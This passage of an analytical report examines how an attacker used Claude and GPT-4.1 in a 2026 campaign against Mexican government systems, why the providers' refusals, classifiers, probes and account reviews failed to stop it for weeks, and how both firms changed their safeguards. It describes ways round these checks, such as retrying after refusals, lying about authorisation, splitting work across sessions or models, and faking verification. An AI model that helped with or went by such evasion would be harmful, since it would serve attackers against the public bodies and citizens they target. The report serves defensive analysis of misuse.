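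The report shows what a proper account could have contained. For the scams, OpenAI describes what its models produced for the users in a section headed "Completions". In another section, on impact, it warns that its main evidence is the scammers' own inputs. A page in that format on the Mexican attacker would have resolved most of the dispute over refusal.

Anthropic's silence is harder to explain, because its September report covers activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that includes the Mexican campaign and the ban. The report doesn't mention Mexico or Gambit in any of its seven subject areas, which include hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The case doesn't seem to appear under another description either, since none of the hacking cases involves a Spanish-speaking attacker breaking into Latin American public bodies.

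Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity, so the report is not a complete list. But one of the report's main themes is that one person can now run a campaign against many victims that would once have needed a team, and few public cases illustrate this better than the Mexican one. Earlier publicity can't explain the omission, because the report includes a Russian espionage group whose method Microsoft had partly described in July and a surveillance product that journalists had written about in 2023.

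The case also did not appear in an earlier report in the series, because the previous one dates from November 2025. Anthropic could have published separately about the case, as it did in February 2026 about rival laboratories copying its models. It may have had a good reason not to, such as a police investigation or a request from a victim, but it gave none in the September report.

A report from Anthropic would have been valuable mainly for information that outsiders cannot recover. Gambit could read the attacker's side of the conversations, but not Anthropic's internal alerts. Only Anthropic knows whether its classifiers flagged the attacker's account in January, whether anyone reviewed it, and whether the system it announced after the summer 2025 extortion campaign was running.

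The September report says that Claude "complied across many sessions without intervention" in one Chinese surveillance case, which shows that Anthropic is willing to publish unflattering details of this kind. On Mexico, Anthropic's public admission is still its representative's statement to Bloomberg that the attacker kept trying until Claude complied.

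## Why the campaign was not stopped for weeks

By Gambit's count, the attacker sent Claude 1,088 prompts over about seven weeks, and Claude objected to some of them from the beginning. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published what its own systems detected during that time. Any explanation of the delay must therefore be partly inferred from the attacker's records, the companies' handling of other cases, and Anthropic's June 2026 study of banned accounts.

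### Claude's refusals

Claude gave good reasons for at least some of its refusals. According to the exchange that Claims Journal reprinted, it called the instructions to delete logs red flags and added that a legitimate tester has to document such actions. Claude was right, and it could tell this from the attacker's instructions alone.

Claude's first refusal delayed the attacker only briefly. SOCRadar reports that the attacker had working code on a government server about 40 minutes later. Gambit Security's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), the blog post that first described the attack, also gives 40 minutes, but as the time it took to get past the guardrails. Both accounts could be right if the code worked almost as soon as Claude began to cooperate, which is plausible because Gambit's log shows Claude editing an attack script eight times in seven minutes.

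A refusal blocks one request but leaves the session and account open, so the user can try again. If a hypothetical model refused a prohibited request 90% of the time, a user who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker learns from each refusal, so their chance of success could be higher.

One explanation for this weakness is that attackers and legitimate security testers make the same requests. This overlap is documented both as a general problem and in the Mexican case. Claude rightly asked the attacker for evidence of authorisation, but it had no way to check the answer.

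Dual use explains the early part of the campaign better than the rest, because the attacker's later requests were more suspicious. Claude may not have connected the warning signs across sessions, because a model normally starts each session without a record of earlier ones unless the user supplies it. An objection in one of the campaign's 34 sessions would therefore not have made Claude more likely to refuse in the next. This is an inference, but it fits Gambit's finding that Claude objected throughout the campaign but kept working.

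### Classifiers and probes

Much less is public about the classifiers and probes. The published accounts of the attacker's records describe refusals by Claude, but no separate system blocking an exchange. Anthropic has not said whether the classifier it announced in August 2025 flagged the attacker or, if it did, whether anyone looked at the flag. Anthropic would need to train the classifier better if it missed the attacker, or add reviewers if nobody read its flags.

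A second explanation is that such systems judge requests one at a time, so they can miss harm that comes from the sequence. Check Point Research reports that more advanced attackers systematically break their tasks into smaller requests that look less risky. Some don't need to get past a refusal. Check Point Research also describes Bissa Scanner, a hacking platform with more than 900 confirmed compromises. Its operator used Claude to read and troubleshoot the platform's code, which looks much like troubleshooting any other program, and researchers documented no jailbreak.

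Anthropic has more or less acknowledged the gap in its detection. In June 2026, almost four months after the Mexican campaign ended, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reported that the company was still developing signals to detect multistep autonomous attacks. Guru, Moix and Klein all work on the subject at Anthropic, so the gap is documented, but it is an inference that the Mexican attacker got through because of it.

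This explanation has limits in Anthropic's case. The company had caught GTG-1002 in September 2025 because its attack was sustained, so it already had some ability to notice a pattern over time. Some of what Claude produced in the Mexican campaign was also suspicious on its own. Dragos found a 17,000-line program, written entirely by Claude, with 49 modules for tasks such as collecting passwords and moving through a victim's network. Such a toolkit is a good reason to look at the account, although a legitimate tester might want one too.

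The explanation works better for OpenAI, because many of the requests to GPT-4.1 would have looked suspicious only when someone added them up.

### Account review

Account review had the best chance of stopping the attacker, because reviewers can look at weeks of activity together. But the volume alone would not have stood out. Gambit's totals average roughly 22 prompts and a little over 100 commands a day over about 50 days. That is far less activity than GTG-1002's, and a programmer working with a coding agent could easily match it.

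The targets were much more unusual. In a legitimate penetration test, an organisation asks someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. No single client could have authorised attacks on the federal tax authority, the electoral institute, four state governments and a city's water utility. Gambit's Curtis Simpson told Bloomberg that the attacker also asked Claude which other agencies held identity data. A hired tester keeps to an agreed list of systems. Someone who read a few of the sessions together would probably have seen the problem.

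The attacker apparently had more than one Claude account, which may have made the campaign harder to detect. If the attacker spread the work across them, each account would have shown fewer targets, and a reviewer would first have had to link the accounts. Nobody has published how the attacker used them.

A third possible explanation is that Claude's refusals do not by themselves trigger a review of the account. This is an inference with only slight support. No public evidence shows that the refusals led to a timely ban. When Guru and colleagues describe how Anthropic scores the risk from a banned account, they list its safety classifiers and threat intelligence among the inputs but don't mention refusals. However, the score is a research tool, and Anthropic may use refusals elsewhere.

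Security professionals and students also trigger refusals, so it is sensible not to review every one. Repeated refusals to help someone cover their tracks on government servers are a much more specific sign of misuse. If Anthropic's systems ignored them, some of the best evidence that Claude had produced went unused.

A fourth explanation, documented in other cases, is that review happens after the misuse. By Trend Micro's count, the attacker had compromised six government entities by 4 January. Anthropic reportedly detected GTG-1002 within two weeks of its first confirmed attack and banned accounts over the next ten days. At that pace, it would have noticed the Mexican attacker around 10 January, too late for those six entities but about five weeks before the campaign ended. These dates suggest that slow review can explain why the first break-ins were not prevented, but not why the attacker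 had access to Claude for weeks afterward.

Other campaigns have also continued for weeks. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes one group that used a stolen API key for about three weeks and another attacker who used stolen keys for a month. In those cases the activity appeared under a legitimate customer's name, which made it harder to spot. Nothing published suggests that the attacker in the Mexican campaign was hidden in this way.

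### What Anthropic's banned accounts looked like

Anthropic's June study helps explain why reviewers can overlook a dangerous account. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, which produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

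About 80% of these attackers had misused Claude Code. Most had used Claude to prepare for attacks, and 560 had used it to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it as the Mexican attacker did to move from one compromised machine to others on the same network (lateral movement).

The researchers found few traits that separated the most dangerous accounts from the rest. The number of techniques an account used explained only about 7% of the variation in risk scores (r = 0.27). The median account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 and received the maximum risk score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

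Attackers' skill made little difference to how many techniques they used. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A long list of techniques once suggested an experienced team, but a beginner can now get such a list from a model. Attackers using Claude Code, the API or the chat interface also had statistically indistinguishable risk scores, so the choice of product did not show which attackers were more dangerous.

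Lateral movement was the best single marker of risk. Accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The gap is modest, and the scoring method may explain some of it, since the study describes lateral movement as carrying one of the highest risk weights.

A reviewer with time to examine only a few of these accounts would have trouble choosing them. Selecting accounts that use Claude Code would still leave four fifths of them, and ranking by number of techniques would put some low-risk accounts above GTG-1002. According to Guru and colleagues, GTG-1002 was distinguished by the software around the model, which let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in a row with little human input. The Mexican attacker relied less on such software, giving Claude a new prompt for about every five commands, so a system designed to detect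 highly autonomous attacks might have ranked that account even lower.

The study covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught and who left enough detail to analyse, and it has no comparison group of innocent users. It shows that dangerous attackers can resemble less dangerous ones, but the idea that they also resemble legitimate testers and programmers is a further inference. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though the researchers accept that better detection may have contributed.

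Guru and colleagues write that automated safeguards and human investigators both helped to find the accounts, but they do not say how many each found. They also do not say how long the accounts had been active before the bans, which is the biggest omission for the Mexican case. The Mexican attacker's accounts could be among the 832, since Anthropic banned them within the study period, but the data are anonymous.

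### Finding a few attackers among millions of users

Reviewers also have to find attackers among all other users, which is harder than ranking known attackers. Outsiders can't calculate how hard it is because Anthropic does not publish the necessary figures. Martin (2026) noted in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that even the detailed September report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. All the numbers in the following example are therefore invented.

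Suppose that a provider has 10 million accounts and that attackers hold 1,000 of them. Its detector catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would then flag 950 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would lock out more than ten innocent users for each attacker.

Suppose the provider then adds a second, independent check and bans only the accounts that both checks flag. Of the accounts the first check flagged, the second also flags 80% of the attackers and 1% of the innocent users.

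| Invented example | Attackers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Attackers as a share of those flagged | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 950 | About 10,000 | About 9% | 50 |
| Detector and second check | 760 | About 100 | About 88% | 240 |

Most of the bans are now correct, but the provider misses nearly five times as many attackers as before. It could catch more of them by loosening the second check, but it would then ban more innocent customers.

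The result also depends on the second check being independent of the detector. Many of the innocent users the detector flags would be security testers, and a second check might well find them suspicious for the same reasons. If it confirmed 20% of the flagged innocent users instead of 1%, about 2,000 of them would be banned along with the 760 attackers, and most of the bans would again be wrong.

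Watching an account for longer helps a provider tell attackers from innocent users, but it also gives an attack time to continue. Suppose a classifier checks each request separately, flagging 1% of an attacker's requests and 0.1% of an innocent user's. Over 1,088 requests, the number of prompts in the Mexican campaign, the attacker would almost certainly be flagged at least once, but so would about 66% of equally active innocent users. A provider therefore can't sensibly ban people after a single flag. If it waited for five flags, it would catch about 98% of such attackers and only about 0.5% of the innocent users. But the fifth flag would arrive, on average, after 500 of the attacker's requests, when an attack like the Mexican one would be almost half over.

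This calculation also assumes that flags are independent of each other. It does little to separate attackers from professional testers, whose requests would be flagged about as often. To tell them apart, the provider needs evidence about whether the customer has permission to test the systems, either from the customer or from the choice of targets.

The rarity of attackers helps explain a slow response, but it is a weaker excuse when the evidence is specific. In the first example, the detector's flag is 950 times as likely for an attacker as for an innocent user, but that is not enough for a ban because innocent users outnumber attackers by about 10,000 to one. The second check adds evidence that is 80 times as likely for an attacker, which is enough to make most bans correct. Break-ins at several unrelated government bodies, together with requests to destroy the traces, would probably be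 stronger evidence than either. The difficulty was getting somebody to look at the account, and the decision should have been fairly easy after that.

### Two providers and one outside tip

A fifth possible explanation for the delay is that the attacker split the work between two companies' models. The split is documented, but its effect on detection is inferred. It probably explains little of Anthropic's delay, because Anthropic could see Claude running commands on live government systems without knowing about GPT-4.1. The attacker also fed GPT-4.1's findings into new Claude sessions, so part of the work done with OpenAI's model passed through Anthropic's systems.

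Anthropic may have been able to see even more. The toolkit that Dragos attributes to Claude is about as long as the 17,550-line program that sent server data to GPT-4.1. If they are the same program, Claude wrote the code that connected the two models, and Anthropic could have seen from its logs how the whole operation fitted together. Neither Dragos nor SOCRadar says they are the same program, and the similar length could be a coincidence.

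The split of work between Claude and ChatGPT matters more for OpenAI, which received the collected data after the break-in and did not see the commands used to obtain it. OpenAI would have had to infer a crime from what looked like the records of a large organisation's servers.

Some criminals deliberately divide work between models to avoid attention. Check Point Research describes EvilTokens, a phishing service whose operators used an OpenAI model to translate stolen emails, a task that looks harmless to the provider, and kept the riskiest writing on openly available models hosted elsewhere. There is no comparable evidence that the attacker in the Mexican case used two models to avoid attention. The attacker may have found Claude better at hacking and GPT-4.1 convenient for processing large amounts of text.

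An outside tip could also have alerted the companies, but the only one known to have reached them, from Gambit, came too late to prevent most of the damage. Dragos dates Gambit's recovery of the attacker's materials to late February, while Gambit dates the end of the campaign to mid-February. If both dates are right, Gambit's tip cannot have ended the campaign.

Dragos's date may be imprecise, though. Gambit published its first post on 24 February, which would have left very little time to recover the records, analyse them and contact two AI companies.

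### Who should have stopped the attacker

Critics have focused on how late the AI companies acted. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's statement that its latest model had better misuse detection, and commented that the improvement came too late for 195 million Mexican taxpayers. The figure is for records, not people, but the criticism is still valid because a safeguard in a later model can't protect people whose data an attacker has already copied.

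In May, VentureBeat went further and argued that the weakness was architectural. It compared Claude to a "confused deputy", a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of the wrong person. The comparison fits the Mexican hack less well than it fits attacks in which an outsider takes over a victim's own AI assistant. Claude had no legitimate authority over the government's servers and did technical work using access the attacker supplied. VentureBeat's broader point still applies, because Claude did this work without Anthropic having established that the attacker had a right to request it.

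Most of the security companies that examined the case put more weight on weaknesses in the victims' systems. SOCRadar reports that unsupported software, known flaws and reused passwords made the attack possible, and concludes that fixing these problems would do more than waiting for better guardrails. Dragos also found that the intrusion relied on familiar weaknesses, and warned that organisations without basic controls are at greater risk because AI can exploit those weaknesses quickly.

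The evidence for this view is good. All 20 of the attacker's tailored exploits targeted flaws that were already public. The attacker used the same models against the Monterrey water utility, which had better patching and password management than other victims, and got much less. This is only one case, and the attacker may have put less effort into it, but it is the closest thing to a comparison in this campaign.

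Kunda (2026), in *The first AI-operated breach wasn't an AI safety failure*, blames weak identity governance (control over who can log in to what), especially "standing access", or permissions that stay active when nobody needs them. This explains the intrusion's spread better than its start. SOCRadar reports that stolen credentials helped the attacker move through networks, but that the attacker first got into the tax authority by running code on a public-facing server. Tighter permissions could have contained that break-in but not prevented it.

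Gambit wrote in its February post that no amount of spending on prevention would have made the attack impossible, and that this was "not a failure of any specific team or tool". Gambit is probably right that no large organisation can close every gap, but it is too generous to everyone involved. Software updates could have closed some of the gaps that the attacker used, and a ban in January would have denied the attacker several weeks with Claude.

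These companies also sell the kinds of products and services they recommend. Gambit helps customers recover from attacks, SOCRadar looks for exposed systems, and Oleria, which published Kunda's article on its website, sells identity security. None of them sells account monitoring to AI companies, which may explain why their advice is mostly for the victims. Anthropic also has an interest in focusing on what victims should do, and its September report stresses that the attacks it describes used familiar methods such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices.

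Much of the disagreement comes from not separating the break-ins from the attacker's continued use of the models. Weak government systems are the main reason the attacker could get in and take so much. The attacker could have turned to another model after a ban, so even a perfect response from Anthropic and OpenAI would not have made those systems safe. Patching the systems would also have protected the records from attackers who used no AI.

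Unpatched servers in Mexico do not explain why the attacker's Anthropic account stayed open. Anthropic had the attacker's conversations, Claude's refusals and the commands in its own systems, and it had said in August 2025 that it was building detection for this kind of campaign. Judging by how it handled GTG-1002, it should have caught the attacker by mid-January. OpenAI had less to go on, but thousands of reports about one tax authority's servers should have prompted it to ask who the customer was.

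## Anthropic's safeguard changes in 2026

When Bloomberg asked about the Mexican hack in February 2026, Anthropic named only one specific safeguard, the probes in Claude Opus 4.6. Between April and October, the company added much stricter measures. It began blocking some hacking requests outright, made security professionals apply for exemptions, and either withheld its most capable models from the public or released them with filters. Many of these changes would have obstructed the Mexican attacker, but Anthropic gave other reasons for them in its announcements.

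### How a probe works

For each word or part of a word, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. These reflect what the text is about, and often whether it concerns something harmful. A probe turns one of these lists into a single score.

To build the simplest kind, a linear probe, developers run many harmful and harmless exchanges through the model and record the activations from each as a vector, h. They then fit a vector of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low. When someone uses the model, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds the constant:

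score = w·h + b

If the score is above a threshold that the developers have chosen, the system flags or blocks the exchange.

A real vector has thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If h = (2, 1, −1), w = (0.5, 1, −0.5) and b = −1, the score is 1 + 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. A threshold of 1 would flag this exchange, but a threshold of 2 would not.

Probes add little computation because the model already computes h to write its answer. If h had 10,000 entries, the probe would add about 10,000 multiplications for each piece of text. A separate classifier with a billion parameters would need about a billion, or 100,000 times as many. A company can therefore run probes on all its traffic and save slower checks for whatever the probes flag.

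A probe can use only the information in a model's activations, so it can't check a user's claim of authorisation any better than the model can. Each probe also works on only one model, because the same activation can mean something different in another model.

### Opus 4.6 and the dates

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). That was about ten days before the campaign ended, by Gambit's dates, and almost three weeks before Bloomberg's story, so the probes can't have been a response to the public disclosure. They are also unlikely to have been a response to a private tip, because Dragos dates Gambit's recovery of the attacker's records to late February.

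As background to the safeguard changes, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 cites the extortion campaign of summer 2025 and GTG-1002, and says that the new model was noticeably better at hacking than its predecessor. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, when given 30 attempts at each. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, who tested the model for Anthropic, used it to find more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. The attacker in the Mexican hack didn't need to find new flaws because they exploited known ones.

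Anthropic also described a more limited safeguard at launch than it later did to Bloomberg. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had developed six probes to help it "track different forms of potential misuse", and that it might block abuse in real time "in the near future". Carlini and colleagues likewise presented blocking as a possibility. Three weeks later, Anthropic's representative said the probes could disrupt misuse. Anthropic may have switched on blocking in the meantime, or the representative may have meant that a flag could lead to a ban.

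Anthropic did not say in its launch material that the probes covered older models. It would have had to train separate probes for Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it announced none. The attacker must have used older models for about the first 40 days, so the safeguard that Anthropic cited to Bloomberg could have affected only the last days of the campaign, and only if the attacker had switched models.

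It is also unclear how well the probes worked. The two launch posts and the system card's section on hacking give no error rate for them. Anthropic evidently measures such errors for at least some of its systems, since it reports elsewhere in the card that it cut false positives 15-fold in a safeguard that protects Claude from malicious instructions hidden in web pages.

The closest published figures are for refusals. Anthropic gave Claude Code 49 malicious requests and 61 dual-use or harmless ones, ten times each. It then repeated the test with the product's protections, which are extra instructions and a reminder to consider whether a file is malicious.

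| Model | Malicious requests refused, without protections | Malicious requests refused, with protections | Dual-use and harmless requests completed, with protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 83.2% | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 63.1% | 95.1% | 98.2% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 69.4% | 96.7% | 86.1% |

With the protections on, Opus 4.6 refused all but 2 of 490 malicious attempts, while Opus 4.5 failed to refuse 13 and Sonnet 4.5 failed to refuse 24. These low failure rates contrast with the hack, in which the attacker got an older Claude model to run thousands of commands. The likely reason for the difference is that the test used a fixed set of prompts, while the attacker could lie about the purpose of the work and try again after every refusal.

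### Blocking begins in April

By 6 April, Anthropic was blocking hacking requests as users made them. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported that Claude Code had stopped helping security researchers with exploit development and vulnerability analysis that it had handled days earlier. They received an error message that their requests had triggered restrictions on "violative cyber content".

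This was the first change that could have been a response to the Mexican hack, since it came less than six weeks after Bloomberg's story. But Anthropic had already said on 5 February that it might introduce blocking, so the disclosure could at most have sped up the change.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could repair important software first. An outside summary of the model's system card, *Section 3*, describes monitoring probes combined with access limited to vetted partners. By June about 200 organisations had access, according to the security news site SC Media.

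In theory, restricting access is the strongest safeguard, because attackers can't wear down the refusals of a model they can't use. But Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. Restricting access to new models would also have made little difference in Mexico, where the attacker succeeded with models that anyone could pay to use.

Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic released to everyone later in April, was more relevant to that kind of attack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that the model came with safeguards that automatically block prohibited and high-risk hacking requests. Anthropic had also experimented with reducing the model's hacking abilities during training. The company said it wanted to test the safeguards before releasing models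 as capable as Mythos more widely.

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page the company rewrote in October, divides blocked activity into two categories. "Prohibited use" covers work with little or no legitimate defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware or copying out data in bulk. "High-risk dual use" covers work that defenders also do, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building attack tools. Anthropic blocked both by default, but security professionals could apply for an exemption from the dual-use blocks.

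Under this change, the user must first satisfy Anthropic, so telling the model a plausible story should no longer be enough. This addresses the gap VentureBeat criticised in the Mexican case.

### Gaps and false alarms

The blocking described on the help page applied only to Opus and Sonnet, not to Haiku, Anthropic's smallest class of model. Anthropic lists Haiku among the models used in the hacking cases in its September threat report. Haiku may have had other protections, but the page describes none.

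Attackers may have been able to get around the blocks more easily by using older versions of Opus. In *Request blocked by Anthropic*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user asked why Claude had rejected a request. The reply said that the safeguards on Opus 4.7 were noticeably stricter than those on Opus 4.6, and suggested switching to Opus 4.6 or another company's model.

The same reply says the filter checks the whole conversation and the user's code, so even a harmless message can trigger a block. If so, the filter should do better than one that judges each request alone, but it would still miss a pattern spread over separate sessions, as in Mexico, unless Anthropic also compared those sessions.

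The changes soon caused problems for legitimate users. SC Media, summarising coverage by The Register, reported more than 30 complaints in April on Claude Code's page on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Users said that Claude had refused prompts in Russian and flagged teaching material for security courses. That is a small number of complaints for such a widely used product, but most people whose requests are blocked probably don't report it.

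### Exemptions for security professionals

Anthropic launched the Cyber Verification Program alongside Opus 4.7 to reduce these problems. Applying was free, and Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. An exemption lifted only the dual-use blocks, so even an approved penetration tester could not use Claude to practise copying out large amounts of data. Members also had to let Anthropic retain their data.

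At first, the programme was unavailable to customers who used Claude through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI, and only some third-party tools took part. In *Cyber blocks*, another Cursor thread, a developer of security software wrote that Opus 4.8 had become basically unusable in Cursor. Anthropic had sent the developer to Cursor for an exemption, but Cursor did not yet offer one. SC Media reported that some approved users still ran into blocks when they used the API. Anthropic acknowledged on its help page that it would sometimes reject eligible applicants and block legitimate work by approved users.

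The attacker in the Mexican government hack could have got around the programme by applying as a fake security company or stealing an approved customer's login. Either would have taken more effort than lying to a model, and a false application would have given Anthropic a record to investigate.

### The June updates and Claude Fable 5

On 3 June, Guru and colleagues announced further changes along with their study of 832 banned accounts. Anthropic had updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk attackers and expanded its probes to cover behaviour the study associated with them.

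Guru and colleagues do not say which models received the new detectors, how many more attackers they caught or how many innocent users they flagged. Their main example is GTG-1002, the only campaign Anthropic discusses in its shorter account of the study. The Mexican case may still have influenced the changes, but neither account links a particular safeguard to it.

Six days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, to a restricted group. SC Media reports that Fable 5's safeguards first screened the model's activations for signs of misuse, then used a classifier to make the decision. Anthropic had trained its classifiers on prohibited hacking exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated testers. When the classifiers detected a hacking request, the system either blocked it or passed it to Claude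 Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

Rerouting requests to Opus 4.8 keeps an attacker from using Fable 5's extra ability, but it doesn't necessarily stop the attack. Opus 4.8 came out in May, so it was newer than any model the attacker in the Mexican hack could have used, and probably better at hacking. Protection against a similar campaign therefore depended on the separate blocks on Opus 4.8.

LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that the safeguards sent users to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that also includes requests about biology, chemistry and copying AI models. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took 5% to be the false-positive rate, and said that legitimate security prompts had triggered the safeguards far more often in testing, and that even routine terms such as "CVE", the catalogue label for a known software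 flaw, frequently did so.

The two figures measure different things. Suppose that 3% of all sessions involve security work, and that the safeguards interrupt all of those and 1% of the rest. They would then affect about 4% of sessions overall, which is below 5%, but the model would be useless for security work. An average over all users is therefore a poor measure of how much the safeguards hinder defenders.

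Anthropic admitted that it had misjudged part of the launch and apologised for another set of Fable 5 safeguards, which restricted AI development work without users being told. It agreed to make these safeguards visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

### Fable 5's return and the four categories

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in mid-June, and Anthropic suspended both. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring the models the next day, with further limits meant to address the government's security concerns.

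One of Anthropic's safeguard changes in 2026 was an improved classifier to block a reported technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. GMagazine reports that it stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases but caused more false positives in routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would stop others. Government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards considered them extraordinarily strong.

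When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its classifiers should block. The company divided security work into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The table matches some of the attacker's known activities in the Mexican campaign to the closest entry on the list.

| Activity in the Mexican campaign | Closest entry on Anthropic's list | What Fable 5 should do |
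|---|---|---|
| Telling Claude to delete logs and hide command history | Log tampering (prohibited) | Block |
| Copying records out of government systems | Exfiltration of stolen data (prohibited) | Block |
| Improving a program that controls hijacked machines | Malware development and command-and-control (prohibited) | Block |
| Writing and revising attack scripts | Exploit development (high-risk dual use) | Block for now |
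| Guessing passwords at the Monterrey water utility | Credential attacks (high-risk dual use) | Block for now |
| Asking which other agencies held identity data | Open-source intelligence (low-risk dual use) | Often allow, but block a large fraction |

If the classifiers worked as intended, Fable 5 would have refused or rerouted nearly every important request in the campaign, whatever the attacker said about authorisation. The classifiers would have been less likely to flag the work the attacker gave to GPT-4.1, because analysing data from servers resembles log analysis, which Anthropic lists as benign.

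Anthropic also blocks many requests that it considers fairly safe. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A request has to look clearly harmless to get through, so fewer attackers can pass off an attack as ordinary work. The margin also blocks harmless requests, mainly from defenders, because theirs are the most likely to resemble attacks.

In the same post, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily attackers can find it and put it to use. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other factors.

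The Mexican case shows a difficulty with that rule. The techniques were mostly familiar, so a strict assessor might conclude that Claude added little beyond speed. But Anthropic's draft gives its top score for capability to a jailbreak that significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused, and it lets assessors raise the final rating. A fair rating of the Mexican jailbreak would depend heavily on how much weight assessors gave to speed.

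### The October tiers and Fable 5.2

Over the summer and autumn, Anthropic moved towards giving more defenders access to its strongest models. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced an expansion of the verification programme and $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. In October, Anthropic replaced the single level of exemption with three, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. According to the rewritten help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, all three include Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

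Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new organisation that seeks Specialized Access. Anthropic now aims to answer applications within seven business days, up from two. The programme is also available on Google's cloud service and, for some customers, on Amazon Bedrock.

The new terms address the risk that someone steals an approved customer's access. By 15 December, members with Defense Access must adopt a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software. Until then, their keys expire every seven days. A thief could otherwise use a stolen key for weeks, as happened in two of the cases in Anthropic's September report.

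By default, members must also accept human review of automated safety flags. A firm commitment to review is an improvement, but it applies to customers whose identities Anthropic has already checked and does not cover attackers with ordinary accounts.

The terms are awkward for professional penetration testers, who mostly work on other people's systems, because approval covers only an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A company that wants to use its access for clients must apply again for each service, and Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for products that customers use themselves. Users without approval can still use the public models to review code, find flaws in their own software and sort security alerts. However, Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, even though it categorised reverse engineering malware as benign when Fable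 5 returned.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The October terms extend to new models, so approved defenders should be able to use Mythos 5.2 under them. The public gets Fable 5.2. An anonymous user like the Mexican attacker would now have to choose between Fable, which has the widest safety margin, and the cheaper Claude models that most attackers in the September report had used.

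## OpenAI's safeguard changes in 2026

OpenAI made its most important change to how it polices hacking on 5 February 2026, about ten days before the Mexican campaign ended and 20 days before Bloomberg reported it. It introduced a new monitoring system with its latest coding model and began asking some users to prove who they were. Over the rest of the year it extended both measures to other models. OpenAI did not link them to the Mexican case when it announced them, and the new monitoring apparently never covered GPT-4.1, which API customers can still use.

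### Plans that predate the disclosure

OpenAI had been preparing these changes since at least December 2025. That month, it said it would soon give customers working on cyber defence tiered access to stronger capabilities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose 'High' Cybersecurity Risk* (2025). VentureBeat reported that OpenAI was already testing the idea with invited users when it released GPT-5.2-Codex the same month.

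The February launch followed from an internal risk rating. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI cannot release a model rated "High" for hacking until it has safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026). A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the rating a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. In tests on simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

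GPT-5.4 followed on 5 March, eight days after Bloomberg's story. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* describes it as the first general-purpose model with these protections, which applied in both ChatGPT and the API. On 14 April, four days after Gambit's technical report, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was opening its access programme to thousands of individual defenders. OpenAI would have had little time to design either change as a response to the Mexican case. Its explanation was that it was preparing for more capable models.

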